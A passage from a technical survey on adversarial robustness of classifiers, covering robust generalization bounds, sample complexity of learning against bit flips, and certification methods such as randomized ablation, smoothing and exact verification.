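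(B̃/√m) · s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_L · ( Σ (a_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a term for the probability of failure. L is the number of layers, and B̃ is the largest Euclidean length of any altered training input. Replacing B̃ with B, the largest length before the attack, gives a known bound for ordinary learning.

The standard proof approximates all networks in the class by a finite collection, one layer at a time, with the inputs fixed, but under attack each network has its own worst inputs. Xiao and colleagues observe that the worst-case losses of two networks differ by no more than their losses do at one altered input, the worst one for the network with the larger worst-case loss. They then approximate each layer for all permitted inputs at once.

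The printed definition lets the approximating weights depend on the input, which is too weak because the worst input may depend on the approximation. A limit on the l_1 norm repairs this step by allowing one approximation that is close to a layer's weights for every input of limited length, without changing the size of the collection.

The bound still depends on the dimension d through B̃, which is at most B + ε for p ≤ 2 and B + ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p) for larger p. For l_∞ attacks, this is B + ε√d. The added term matters little for small changes to images. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image with every coordinate at 0.5 has length 27.7, and an l_∞ change of 8/255 adds at most 1.74, or about 6 percent. Changing k coordinates adds at most √k if they stay within [0,1], and the bound becomes infinite only if sparse changes are uncapped.

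The dimension can also enter through a_i. A later version of the ordinary bound sums the Euclidean lengths of groups of weights instead of the absolute values of the weights, which can make the total smaller by a factor of up to √d. Xiao and colleagues' bound matches the earlier version, and they consider the difference minor.

Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with about 96 percent robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47 percent on test images. A 6 percent increase in B̃ cannot account for this gap. Robust training may need larger weights or leave smaller margins, which would raise the bound, but the bound may also be too loose to explain the gap.

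### Truncated rules under sparse changes

For sparse changes of unlimited size, none of these norm-based bounds applies, and linear rules are useless anyway. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, instead studied truncated linear rules, which drop the k largest and k smallest products w_i x_i. They proved that for every distribution and every k below d/2, RERM on this class has a robust error of at most

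R* + c √( d · log( (em/d) · [C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)] ) / m ) + 5 √( 2 log(8/ρ) / m ).

R* is again the best-in-class robust error, C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j of d coordinates, and c is an unspecified constant. The theorem requires more than d + 1 examples. It shows that a proper learner is enough for this class, provided it can minimize the robust training error exactly.

The proof counts the patterns of robust errors that truncated rules can produce on m examples. A truncated total is not linear in w, but the signs of linear expressions determine its sign. The signs of the differences w_i x_i − w_j x_j give the order of the products, which determines which ones remain after truncation. The sign of their sum is the rule's output. For example, with four coordinates, k = 1 and products −5, 4, −2 and −3, six comparisons show that −3 and −2 remain. Their sum is negative, so the rule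 outputs −.

Under attack, only the extremes, the smallest and largest possible totals, matter. As in the earlier worst-case count, these are the sums of the d − 2k smallest and the d − 2k largest products. The extremes can differ from these sums if too few weights are nonzero, a case the proof handles separately. In the example, the extremes are −8 and 2, which have different signs, so changing one coordinate can flip the answer. Because both extremes are sums of d − 2k products, the same encoding also covers the robust error.

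Each example needs C(d, 2k) sums and C(d, 2) comparisons. All are linear in the d weights, so Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns to a polynomial of degree d in m.

For 28 by 28 greyscale images and k = 20, C(784, 40) is about e^155. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the first square root is about 1.45 before multiplying by c. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative unless c is well below 1. Reducing the square root to 0.1 takes about 13 million examples.

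Counting in two stages improves this. The comparisons alone divide the possible weights into groups within which the order of the products is fixed for every example. Within a group, a single known sum determines whether the rule is robust on a given example, so there is no need to count all C(d, 2k) sums. The logarithm in the bound then becomes

log( (em/d) · C(d, 2) ) + log( em/d ),

which does not depend on k. The square root falls from 1.45 to about 0.55 at 60,000 examples, and it reaches 0.1 at about 2.4 million. This is still a large number, but the budget k no longer raises it.

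### Where robustness needs √d times as many examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* studies two normally distributed classes with means θ and −θ, where ‖θ‖_2 is about √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). A learner that sees one example (x, y) and uses yx as its weights has an ordinary error of at most 1 percent with high probability. For robustness at a constant radius ε of up to ¼, averaging y_i x_i over order ε²√d examples is enough. If θ is random, any learner with fewer than order ε²√d/log d examples has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

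The dual norm explains the gap. The noise in the average has standard deviation σ/√m per coordinate. It barely affects the ordinary score, because errors in different coordinates partly cancel. But an l_∞ adversary can lower the score by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values, so the errors don't cancel. When noise dominates the weights, that sum is about 0.8dσ/√m. The reduction stays below the signal, which is about d, only if m exceeds about 0.64ε²σ². This threshold is of order ε²√d, since σ² is of order √d.

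When d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = ¼ and θ = (1, …, 1), training on one example gives a typical score about four standard deviations above zero. The adversary can lower the score by slightly more than that amount, so the robust error is around one half. With four examples, the score stays about 3.4 standard deviations above zero under attack, so the robust error is 0.03 percent. When d = 10^8 and σ = 50, the learner still needs only one example to classify accurately, but it needs more than 100 to be robust at the same radius.

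The adversary in the lower bound uses only one perturbation per class and does not need to see the classifier, so the bound holds even if the learner hides its weights.

In a second family of distributions from the same work, the number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the class of rules. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and each coordinate agrees with its class's reference string with probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear rules again need many more for l_∞ robustness. But a rule that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no additional examples. MNIST images are close to binary, and adding such a rounding step made networks robust with fewer training images.

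All these sample sizes are far below the distribution-free theorem's worst case. For linear rules with d = 10,000, its bound is on the order of a million examples for 1 percent error, with or without an adversary. On the normal distributions above, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs a few.

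## Binary inputs and the question of when the correct label may change

Many inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, such as which functions a program calls. Each coordinate is 0 or 1, so an adversary can only flip it, which makes every |δ_i| either 0 or 1. Since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to a positive power, Σ|δ_i|^p equals the number of flipped bits for every finite p above 0. An l_p ball of radius ε is therefore a sparse set with a budget of ε^p flips, rounded down. The l_∞ ball allows no change if its radius is below 1, and every change otherwise. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the number of flipped bits, called the Hamming distance, as the only meaningful measure of a change.

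The choice among finite values of p therefore makes no difference on binary inputs, but the definition of an error matters a lot, because flipping one bit can change the correct label.

### Two notions of robust error

Suppose a function c gives the true label of every possible input. The fixed-label robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a random input x, that h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x). This is the usual definition, and the sample bounds use it. The true-label robust error, which the argument from concentration of measure uses, is the probability that h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x). Papers also call the first notion "constant-in-the-ball" or "corrupted-instance" and the second "exact-in-the-ball" or "error-region".

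The conjunction "x_1 and x_2 and x_3" is + only when all three bits are 1. For inputs that are all equally likely, the table compares a classifier that computes this function perfectly with one that always answers −.

| Classifier | Notion | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true function | Fixed-label | 0% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |
| The true function | True-label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
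| Always − | Fixed-label | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Always − | True-label | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 100% |

At k = 1, the perfect classifier has a fixed-label error on any input with two or three of the relevant bits set to 1, because one flip can change its answer. The constant classifier's fixed-label error is 12.5 percent, the lowest any classifier can achieve. It ranks above the perfect classifier under this notion but below it under the true-label notion.

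Parity functions, whose value depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, are the extreme case. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so the true function has a fixed-label robust error of 100 percent at k = 1.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, measured the difference on a standard learner for monotone conjunctions, which are conjunctions without negated variables. The learner starts with the conjunction of all d variables and, for each + example, drops the variables that are 0 in it. They used 100 variables and 7,232 uniformly random examples. When the target had 20 variables, only about one input in a million was +, so the learner almost always returned the conjunction of all 100. An adversary had to flip about 50 bits on average to cause an error in the fixed-label sense, which makes this classifier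 look very robust. About 10 flips were enough in the true-label sense, because they changed the correct label to + while the classifier still answered −.

### One flip is too many for arbitrary data

Under the true-label notion, c itself is always perfectly robust, but finding it can be difficult. Gourdeau and colleagues call a class efficiently learnable if the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with d and with the required accuracy and confidence. They prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, only trivial classes are efficiently learnable, even when the adversary can flip just one bit. A trivial class has at most two functions, and if it has two, they differ on every input.

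For example, suppose the target is either "x_1" or "x_2" and the two bits are equal in all the data. The learner then cannot determine from any number of examples which function is correct. If the adversary flips one of the two bits, the functions disagree, so any answer the learner gives is wrong for one of them. The adversary can do this on every input, so the learner's robust error is at least 50 percent for at least one of the two targets.

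The same argument works for any two functions that agree on one input and disagree on another. A path from the first input to the second, changing one bit at a time, has a last point before the functions first disagree. If all the data is at that point, the examples look the same under both functions, but one flip reaches an input where the functions disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution that gives every input some probability but makes the informative ones so rare that a polynomial number of examples will probably include none of them.

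### Why log d flips is the boundary for conjunctions

More regular data allow some robustness. Gourdeau and colleagues show that monotone conjunctions on uniformly random inputs can be learned efficiently when the budget k is at most a constant times log d, but not when k grows faster than log d.

To see why larger budgets fail, suppose the target is one of two conjunctions, each with 2k variables and none in common. A random input satisfies each conjunction with probability 4^(−k), so a learner with far fewer than 4^k examples will probably see only negative labels and cannot tell which conjunction is the target. But a random input satisfies at least half of a conjunction's variables more than half of the time, and k flips can then satisfy the rest. The other conjunction usually remains false, so the two disagree on the altered input. Whatever the learner returns, its robust error is at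 least about 25 percent for one of the targets.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) made the dependence on k explicit in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, proving that for large d any learner needs nearly 4^k examples when an adversary can flip k of the d input bits. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs only on the order of d examples. With 1,000 variables, 4^k exceeds d once k reaches 5. If k is a·log_2 d for a constant a, then 4^k equals d^(2a), which is polynomial in d. If k grows faster than log d, 4^k outgrows every polynomial in d.

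For budgets of order log d, the standard learner described above is enough. The proof considers short and long targets separately.

- If the target has l variables and l is at most of order log d, + examples are common enough for the learner to recover the target exactly. With uniform inputs, this takes about 2^(l+1)·log(d/ρ) examples, where ρ is the allowed probability of failure. The true-label robust error is then 0 at every budget.
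- If the target is longer, a random input violates about half of its variables, usually too many for the adversary to fix. The learner never drops a variable that belongs to the target, so its conjunction can be true only when the target is. The two can disagree only on inputs that satisfy the target, and the adversary can rarely reach one.

The resulting number of examples is polynomial but can be very large. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the adversary can satisfy a target of 35 variables on 0.8 percent of inputs. To keep the robust error below 1 percent, the learner in this argument recovers every target with fewer than 35 variables exactly. For 34 variables, this takes about 3 × 10^11 examples if a 5 percent chance of failure is allowed.

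The positive result also covers data in which bits depend weakly on each other. It requires only that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor α, a condition called log-Lipschitz.

### Decision lists and parities

A decision list applies a series of tests in order and outputs the label attached to the first test the input passes. In their 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues allow each test to be a conjunction of at most j conditions, for a fixed j. They prove that these lists are also efficiently learnable against log d flips when the distribution is log-Lipschitz. Monotone conjunctions are a special case of decision lists, so the lower bound of nearly 4^k examples still applies, and log d is again the boundary for efficient learning.

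The algorithm is an ordinary learner that aims for a much lower error than the robust error it must guarantee. The proof shows that if the set of inputs where the learner disagrees with the target is small enough, it remains small after we add every input within log d bit flips of it. The proof divides this set into polynomially many regions, each defined by several short clauses that must all hold. If a region has many clauses that share no variables, log d flips can rarely satisfy them all. If it has only a few, fixing the values of their variables splits the region into simpler ones.

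This guarantee requires many examples. For uniform inputs, the number is a polynomial in the inverse of the allowed error, with degree of order 8^j·4^(j²), or 32 for j = 1 and 16,384 for j = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could need far fewer. They also ask whether every efficient ordinary learner is robust to log d flips on uniform inputs, and note that the results for all the classes studied by then suggested that the answer was yes.

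Some classes tolerate far more flips. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a boundary of order d for parities under log-Lipschitz distributions, and for majority functions on uniform inputs. For parities on uniform inputs, each example is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, and d + 10 examples identify the function with more than 99 percent probability. A learner that knows the function exactly makes no true-label errors, no matter how many bits are flipped. Under the fixed-label notion, however, parities cannot be learned robustly.

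### Letting the learner ask for labels

If the problem is missing labels near the training inputs, a natural remedy is to let the learner ask for them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies two kinds of query.

With the first kind of query, the learner asks for the true label of a chosen point near a training example. For conjunctions that may contain negated variables, these queries do not change the log d boundary on uniform inputs. A learner with at most 2^k examples and 2^(k−1) queries still fails for some target, even if it can query points at any distance from the examples, because nearly every answer is −. Monotone conjunctions are easier to learn if the learner can query any point. The all-ones input is always labeled +, and setting one bit at a time to 0 reveals whether the target contains that variable.

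In the second kind of query, the learner submits a whole hypothesis. It receives either confirmation that the hypothesis agrees with the target function everywhere within a given number of flips of a training example, or a point where the two disagree. If that number equals the adversary's budget k, the learner can robustly learn conjunctions under every distribution from a number of examples linear in d. Each counterexample removes at least one condition from the learner's conjunction, so the learner needs at most m + 2d queries for m examples.

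The guarantee fails if the adversary can flip even one more bit than the queries can. Suppose every data point is the all-zeros input, and the target is the conjunction of either the first k or the first k + 1 variables. Both conjunctions are negative at every point within k − 1 flips, so queries limited to that distance cannot distinguish them. An adversary with k flips can set the first k bits to 1, which makes the first conjunction positive and leaves the second negative.

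With real-valued inputs, a learner of thresholds may need unlimited queries, because the replies can come ever closer to the true boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by requiring each counterexample to lie at the centre of a ball of radius r where the hypothesis is wrong everywhere. For halfspaces under l_2 changes, (B/r)² queries per example then suffice, where B bounds the length of the altered inputs. Their bound on the number of examples grows as d³, compared with d for the fixed-label notion.

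### Uniform inputs and √d flips

Diochnos and colleagues bound how many bits an adversary must flip to raise the error of a classifier that already makes some errors. Suppose all d-bit inputs are equally likely, the ordinary error is 1 percent, and d is large. Then about 1.17√d flips raise the true-label robust error to at least 50 percent, and 2.34√d flips raise it to 99 percent. At d = 10,000, these are 117 and 234 flips. For every d, 1.52√d flips are enough to reach 50 percent, which is a slightly weaker bound.

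The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for bit strings. Among all error sets of a given size, a Hamming ball (the strings within a certain number of flips of one string) grows least when we add its neighbours. The strings with the most ones form such a ball, so the bound cannot be improved for general classifiers.

The √d and log d results concern different weaknesses. For a target of 40 variables, a classifier that always answers − has an ordinary error of about 10^−12. When d = 10,000, the isoperimetric bound for an error that small guarantees a robust error of 50 percent only at about 350 flips. But 20 flips are enough for this classifier, because its errors are spread out so that most inputs lie close to an error.

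### Why linear sample bounds still hold

Monotone conjunctions have VC dimension d, so the bagging theorems give a robust learner from a number of examples proportional to d, even against 20 flips. The lower bound for 20 flips is nearly 4^20, or about 10^12, examples. Both results are correct because they use different definitions of robust error. For the target of 40 variables, always predicting − has a fixed-label robust error of only 10^−12, which easily meets the bagging guarantee. Its true-label robust error is 56 percent, since 20 flips can satisfy the target on that share of inputs.

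Under the fixed-label notion, the label of a training input x is the required answer throughout U(x), so the learner can check a hypothesis against that label at every altered input. RERM does this, and the bagging proof relies on it. Under the true-label notion, the same example gives the learner the correct answer only at x.

The assumption that some hypothesis has zero robust error also changes meaning. For fixed labels, it requires inputs with opposite labels to have disjoint perturbation sets. Uniform data violate this at k = 1 for every non-constant target, since some pair of neighbouring inputs must have different labels. For true labels, the target always has zero robust error, so the assumption does not restrict the data.

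If no permitted change alters the true label of any input that occurs, the two notions are the same and the linear bounds apply to both. The examples in which even one flip is too many all violate this condition, because when two functions agree at a point and disagree one flip away, one of them must give different labels at those two points.

Gourdeau and colleagues also construct tasks that satisfy the condition, again using one bit that reveals the label and can be overwritten by an adversary. They include 2k + 1 copies of each remaining bit, so that k flips cannot change the majority in any block. If the original function is hard to learn in reasonable computing time, the robust task is too, under either notion.

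### Choosing a notion

The fixed-label notion suits problems where the permitted changes are known not to affect the correct label, such as altering a few pixels in a clear photograph. It needs only the labels in the data, and it still makes sense when labels are noisy and no true function exists. The main objection is that the correct function can count as fragile under this notion, and a constant function can score better. On binary inputs, this problem grows with the perturbation budget until only constant functions are robust.

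The true-label notion is better when much of the data lie near the real boundary and the harm comes from a wrong answer about the altered input. For example, if eligibility depends on meeting three conditions, an applicant who no longer meets one of them should get a different decision. Diochnos and colleagues recommend this notion as the default because every successful attack under it causes an actual mistake. But evaluating it requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled, and some altered inputs may have no meaningful label. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer this notion, but they concede that requiring correctness throughout a ball may be too strict, since little can be learned under it without strong assumptions about the data.

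Two further definitions avoid some of these objections. One counts an error whenever h(z) differs from h(x), so it needs no labels, but every constant classifier is perfectly robust under it. The other, which Diochnos and colleagues credit to Suggala and co-authors, requires h(z) to differ from both c(x) and c(z). With two labels, this can happen only if the change preserves the true label, so the correct function has no robust error. A learner still needs to know which changes preserve the label, and the training examples do not include this information.

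## Guarantees that can be computed for a given input

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given input alters a given classifier's answer. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have a certificate. If certified accuracy is 60 percent at a budget of k changes, the robust error on the test set is at most 40 percent for any attack within that budget.

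Certificates also help show whether a robust classifier exists for real data. High certified accuracy on new inputs shows that the optimal robust error is low, up to sampling error, without assuming that the data are normally distributed or that the coordinates are independent. Low certified accuracy is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a classifier may be robust on an input even when the method finds no proof.

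### Voting on a few visible pixels

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) train a network on copies of images that each show only *e* randomly chosen pixels. To classify an image, they have the network label many such copies and take the most common label.

An adversary who changes k of the d pixels affects a copy only if at least one changed pixel is visible. Of the C(d, e) ways to choose the visible pixels, C(d − k, e) avoid all the changed ones. A random copy is therefore affected with probability

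Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e).

On all the other copies, the network receives the same input as before, so the vote share of each label can change by at most Δ, however large the pixel changes are. A label with a share above ½ + Δ therefore keeps its majority.

With d = 784 and e = 45, Δ is 0.378 for k = 8, so the winning label needs a vote share above 0.878. For k = 11, it needs more than 0.98. For k = 12, Δ is 0.511, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Any proof that uses only the vote share has this limit, because a network might be right on every unaffected copy and wrong on every affected one.

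Showing fewer pixels raises the limit but makes the copies harder to classify. The table combines the calculated limit with Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits. The median certified budget is the largest k at which certified accuracy is at least 50 percent.

| Visible pixels | Limit for a unanimous vote | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 101 | 32.3% | none |
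| 20 | 26 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 11 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 98.8% | 4 |

Levine and Feizi estimate the share of votes from 10,000 random copies, because there are too many possible copies to count every vote. Each certificate therefore holds with 95 percent confidence. Classifying an image also takes thousands of runs of the network, and the classifier abstains when the vote is too close to call.

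The network's input must mark which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no visible pixel can equal. A method that Lee and co-authors developed at the same time fills hidden pixels with random values, so the network cannot distinguish real values from noise. Its median certified budget on the digits was 4 pixels, compared with 8 for Levine and Feizi's method.

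Ablation lowers accuracy more on colour photographs. With 75 of 1,024 pixels visible on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 93 percent for an unprotected network of the same design, and the median certified budget was 7 pixels. With 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible on ImageNet, accuracy was 61 percent instead of 76, and the median was 16 pixels. Among the ImageNet images certified for the correct label, the median was 33 pixels, just below the maximum of 34 that a unanimous vote can certify, so on those images the proof method limited the certificates more than the network did.

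Levine and Feizi also attacked the digit classifier that keeps 45 pixels visible. On a subset of 275 images, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the classifier err or abstain, compared with 9 for an unprotected network in earlier work. The classifier's true median is therefore probably between 8 and 31, but a certificate based on these votes could never exceed 11.

### Adding noise instead of hiding pixels

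Gaussian smoothing is the usual method for Euclidean changes. It adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and takes the most common label. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this made it possible to certify ImageNet models, which methods without smoothing had been unable to do.

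If the winning label has a share ρ > ½ of the noisy copies, no change of Euclidean length below σt can alter the answer, where t satisfies Φ̄(t) = 1 − ρ. These copies form a cloud centred on the input, and the cloud moves with it. Among all regions that contain a share ρ of the cloud, a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to the move loses the most. The input starts at a distance σt from that boundary, so the label's share stays above ½ for any shorter move. Cohen and co-authors proved this guarantee in 2019.

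With ρ = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, t is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58, regardless of the number of coordinates. The network must still classify noisy images correctly, which limits how large σ can be.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) obtained better certificates for l_1 changes by adding noise drawn uniformly from [−λ, λ] to each coordinate. The noisy copies of an input fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If the adversary changes the input by δ, at most a fraction ‖δ‖_1/(2λ) of the old cube lies outside the new one. As in ablation, the vote share cannot change by more than this fraction, so the certified l_1 radius is λ(2ρ − 1). On ImageNet, this method certified 49 percent of images at radius 1, compared with 40 percent for the best earlier method.

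The best noise does not always have the same shape as the adversary's ball. Yang and colleagues show that for inputs with a vote share barely above ½, the best noise has cube-shaped level sets against l_1 changes and spherical ones against l_2 changes. Against l_∞ changes, the best shape is a complicated polytope, but in high dimensions a sphere does almost as well.

### The barrier for p above 2

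An l_2 certificate of radius R also covers the l_p ball of radius R·d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2, since that ball lies inside the l_2 ball. For l_∞ the radius is R/√d. An l_2 radius of 0.58 therefore gives an l_∞ radius of 2.7/255 on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.4/255 on one of 224 by 224 pixels.

With Gaussian noise, no certificate computed from the vote share alone can avoid this loss. For example, one rule might compare the first coordinate with 0.5, and another the average of all coordinates. Smoothing leaves the decisions of both rules unchanged, and an input at a Euclidean distance of 0.3 from the boundary has the same vote share under either rule. But an l_∞ adversary needs a radius of 0.3 to defeat the first rule and only 0.3/√d, or 0.0054 for d = 3,072, to defeat the second. A certificate that depends only on the vote share must be valid for both rules, so it cannot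 certify an l_∞ radius above 0.0054.

The first rule is 55 times as robust as its certificate shows. The barrier therefore limits what this method can prove, not how robust a rule can be. Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could give stronger certificates.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider independent noise with the same continuous, symmetric distribution in every coordinate. If its variance is σ² and there are two labels, the certified l_p radius is at most

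σ·d^(1/p − 1/2) / √(2(1 − ρ)).

The proof uses a rule that adds up the coordinates. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because the noise in different coordinates partly cancels, while a change of ε in every coordinate moves the sum by εd. At ρ = 0.99, the bound is three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies, so other noise of this kind can improve on Gaussian noise by at most that factor. Uniform noise between −λ and λ, which works well for l_1, certifies an l_∞ radius of less than 2λ/d.

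On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that for a given variance, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often the network gave the correct label. The bounds would matter less if the network had handled some noise distributions much better than others.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution that is the same for every input, even one whose coordinates depend on each other. If this noise guarantees a fixed l_p radius for every base classifier whenever the winning label leads by more than a fixed margin, then its variance in at least 99 percent of the coordinates must grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the input dimension. For l_∞, this rate is d.

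Their theorem has an explicit constant. For an l_∞ radius of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, the root-mean-square noise per coordinate must be at least 0.09 on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.61 on those of 224 by 224, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise would need 2.6 and 18 respectively, so the theorem does not rule out a method that uses much less noise at these sizes. It also does not bound the accuracy of the smoothed classifier. Blum and colleagues infer that the noise must eventually drown out the image, and Yang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence.

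The theorem of Yang and colleagues is the most general of the three because it lets the noise depend on the input in any way. It applies to two labels and to vote shares that exceed ½ by a small constant. It also assumes that, for any two inputs at an l_p distance of at least 1, some base classifier can still distinguish them after smoothing. Under these conditions, the certified radius is at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, and at most a constant for p between 1 and 2. Gaussian noise achieves the same order in both cases.

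The assumption is fairly demanding for l_∞, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two photographs that differ in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, have an l_∞ distance of 1. The noise must leave them distinguishable, even though a photograph classifier doesn't need to tell them apart.

If the noise is allowed to hide such details, it can grow with the resolution. Kumar and colleagues explain that averaging neighbouring pixels in an enlarged picture removes much of the noise, so σ could grow in proportion to √d without hiding the subject. The certified l_∞ radius would then stay constant. When they compared CIFAR-10 images at different resolutions, the larger versions did have larger certified radii for p above 2. ImageNet images are larger than CIFAR-10 images, but they are also harder to classify. At the same σ, their l_2 radii were not much larger, so their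 radii for high p fell almost as fast as the formula predicts.

Yang and colleagues suggest two ways around the barrier. The first is to use more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. Dvijotham and co-authors published a method that does this in 2019, but it is about 100 times slower. The second is to look for smoothing methods that make use of having more than two labels.

The theorem covers only norms, so it doesn't apply to sparse changes. Ablation has a separate limit of about 0.69·d/e pixels. If a fixed number of visible pixels were enough to recognize an image at every resolution, the number of changes that ablation can certify would grow in proportion to d. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the median certified budget was 8 of 784 pixels (about 1 percent), 7 of 1,024 (about 0.7 percent) and 16 of 50,176 (about 0.03 percent).

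### Certificates without random sampling

Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper on localization describes two later improvements on ablation. Jia and co-authors (2022) derived a tighter certificate from the same kind of random vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) removed the randomness by dividing the pixels into non-overlapping groups and having the network cast one vote per group.

Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter only one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most 2. A lead of 19 votes therefore certifies 9 changes. For the same number of visible pixels, the maximum number of changes that can be certified is lower than for random ablation, because 784 pixels make only 17 full groups of 45 and even a unanimous vote certifies just 8 changes. However, the certificate is exact and needs only one run of the network per group.

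Pal and colleagues propose a classifier, Box-NN, that does not use voting. It stores labelled boxes, each of which specifies a range for every pixel, and gives an image the label of the nearest box. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels that fall outside their ranges, since changing exactly those pixels would move the image into the box. This distance does not depend on how far outside its range a pixel falls, so the adversary gains nothing from extreme values.

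Changing one pixel changes the distance to any box by at most 1. Suppose the nearest box is 5 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 32 pixels away. After 13 changes, the first distance is at most 18 and the second at least 19, so the predicted label does not change. In general, Box-NN certifies any number of changes below half the difference between the two distances.

The table gives the median certified budgets that Pal and colleagues report.

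| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Random ablation | 8 | 16 |
| Jia and co-authors | 10 | not reported |
| Separate groups, simple majority | 9 | not reported |
| Separate groups, run-off vote | 12 | not reported |
| Box-NN | 13 | 22 |

The Box-NN medians could be one pixel too high if the experiments followed the paper's formula for certified accuracy. That formula counts a difference of 26 as certifying 13 changes, but the theorem guarantees only 12, because 13 changes could produce a tie.

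At small budgets, some versions of the voting methods certify more images than Box-NN does. Boxes are also hard to learn. Pal and colleagues start with boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjust them by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the certificate. They say this becomes harder on images more complicated than the handwritten digits and items of clothing in the two test sets.

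### Exact verification of ordinary networks

All these methods replace the network's output with a vote or a different classifier. A verifier instead tries to prove that an ordinary network is robust without changing it. This is difficult for sparse changes because there are so many cases. An adversary who can change five pixels in a 28 by 28 image can choose among about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of pixels.

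The verifier in *FocusBranch* bounds the network's nonlinear steps by linear functions, which gives a linear lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others. If this bound stays positive for every other label even when the adversary changes the k pixels that lower it most, the network is robust on that image. The verifier therefore doesn't need to check each set of k pixels separately.

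When the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem. Each part specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of changes within it, assuming the adversary uses the whole budget. The verifier can divide a part either by choosing smaller sets that together cover every case or by fixing one more changed pixel. Both steps restrict the adversary, which tightens the linear bounds. Once the verifier proves a part safe, it can skip every case in that part. If it still can't prove a part safe with all k pixels fixed, an exact optimization solver either completes the proof or finds an adversarial example.

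Given enough time and an exact solver, this procedure proves robustness whenever the network is robust. The tests in *FocusBranch* covered 13 networks with 384 to 34,688 neurons and allowed 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They excluded images for which an attack had already found an adversarial example within the budget. The verifier succeeded on 99.8 percent of the remaining cases with a budget of three changed pixels, 87 percent with five and 57 percent with six.

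Counting the excluded and misclassified images as failures gives a certified accuracy that is easier to compare with the other methods' results. Over the 11 networks tested at five and six pixels, all on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, this accuracy was 58 percent at five pixels and 33 percent at six. At five pixels, the new verifier proved robustness in 641 of the 740 cases, compared with 375 for an earlier verifier based on Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's work on the convex hull of sparse changes.

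Network size remains the main obstacle for the verifier. The tests on the largest network and on the only CIFAR-10 network covered just ten images each, with a budget of three pixels. On the largest network, the verifier took an average of 13 minutes for each image it proved robust. Ablation, by contrast, works with ResNet-50, a standard network for large photographs, because it uses only the network's outputs and doesn't analyse its layers.

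## Whether robustness to one perturbation set carries over to another

A guarantee for one perturbation set also holds for every set inside it. For l_p balls with different p, this containment usually gives only a very weak guarantee. The table shows what four guarantees cover on a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. The last column gives the number of pixels that an adversary may change completely under each guarantee.

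| Guarantee | l_1 radius covered | l_2 radius covered | l_∞ radius covered | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 ball, radius 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 | 4 |
| l_2 ball, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0 |
| l_∞ ball, radius 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8/255 | 0 |
| Any change to 20 pixels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A particular classifier may be robust well beyond what containment guarantees. How far its robustness carries over depends on the shape of its decision boundary.

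### Combining an l_1 and an l_∞ guarantee

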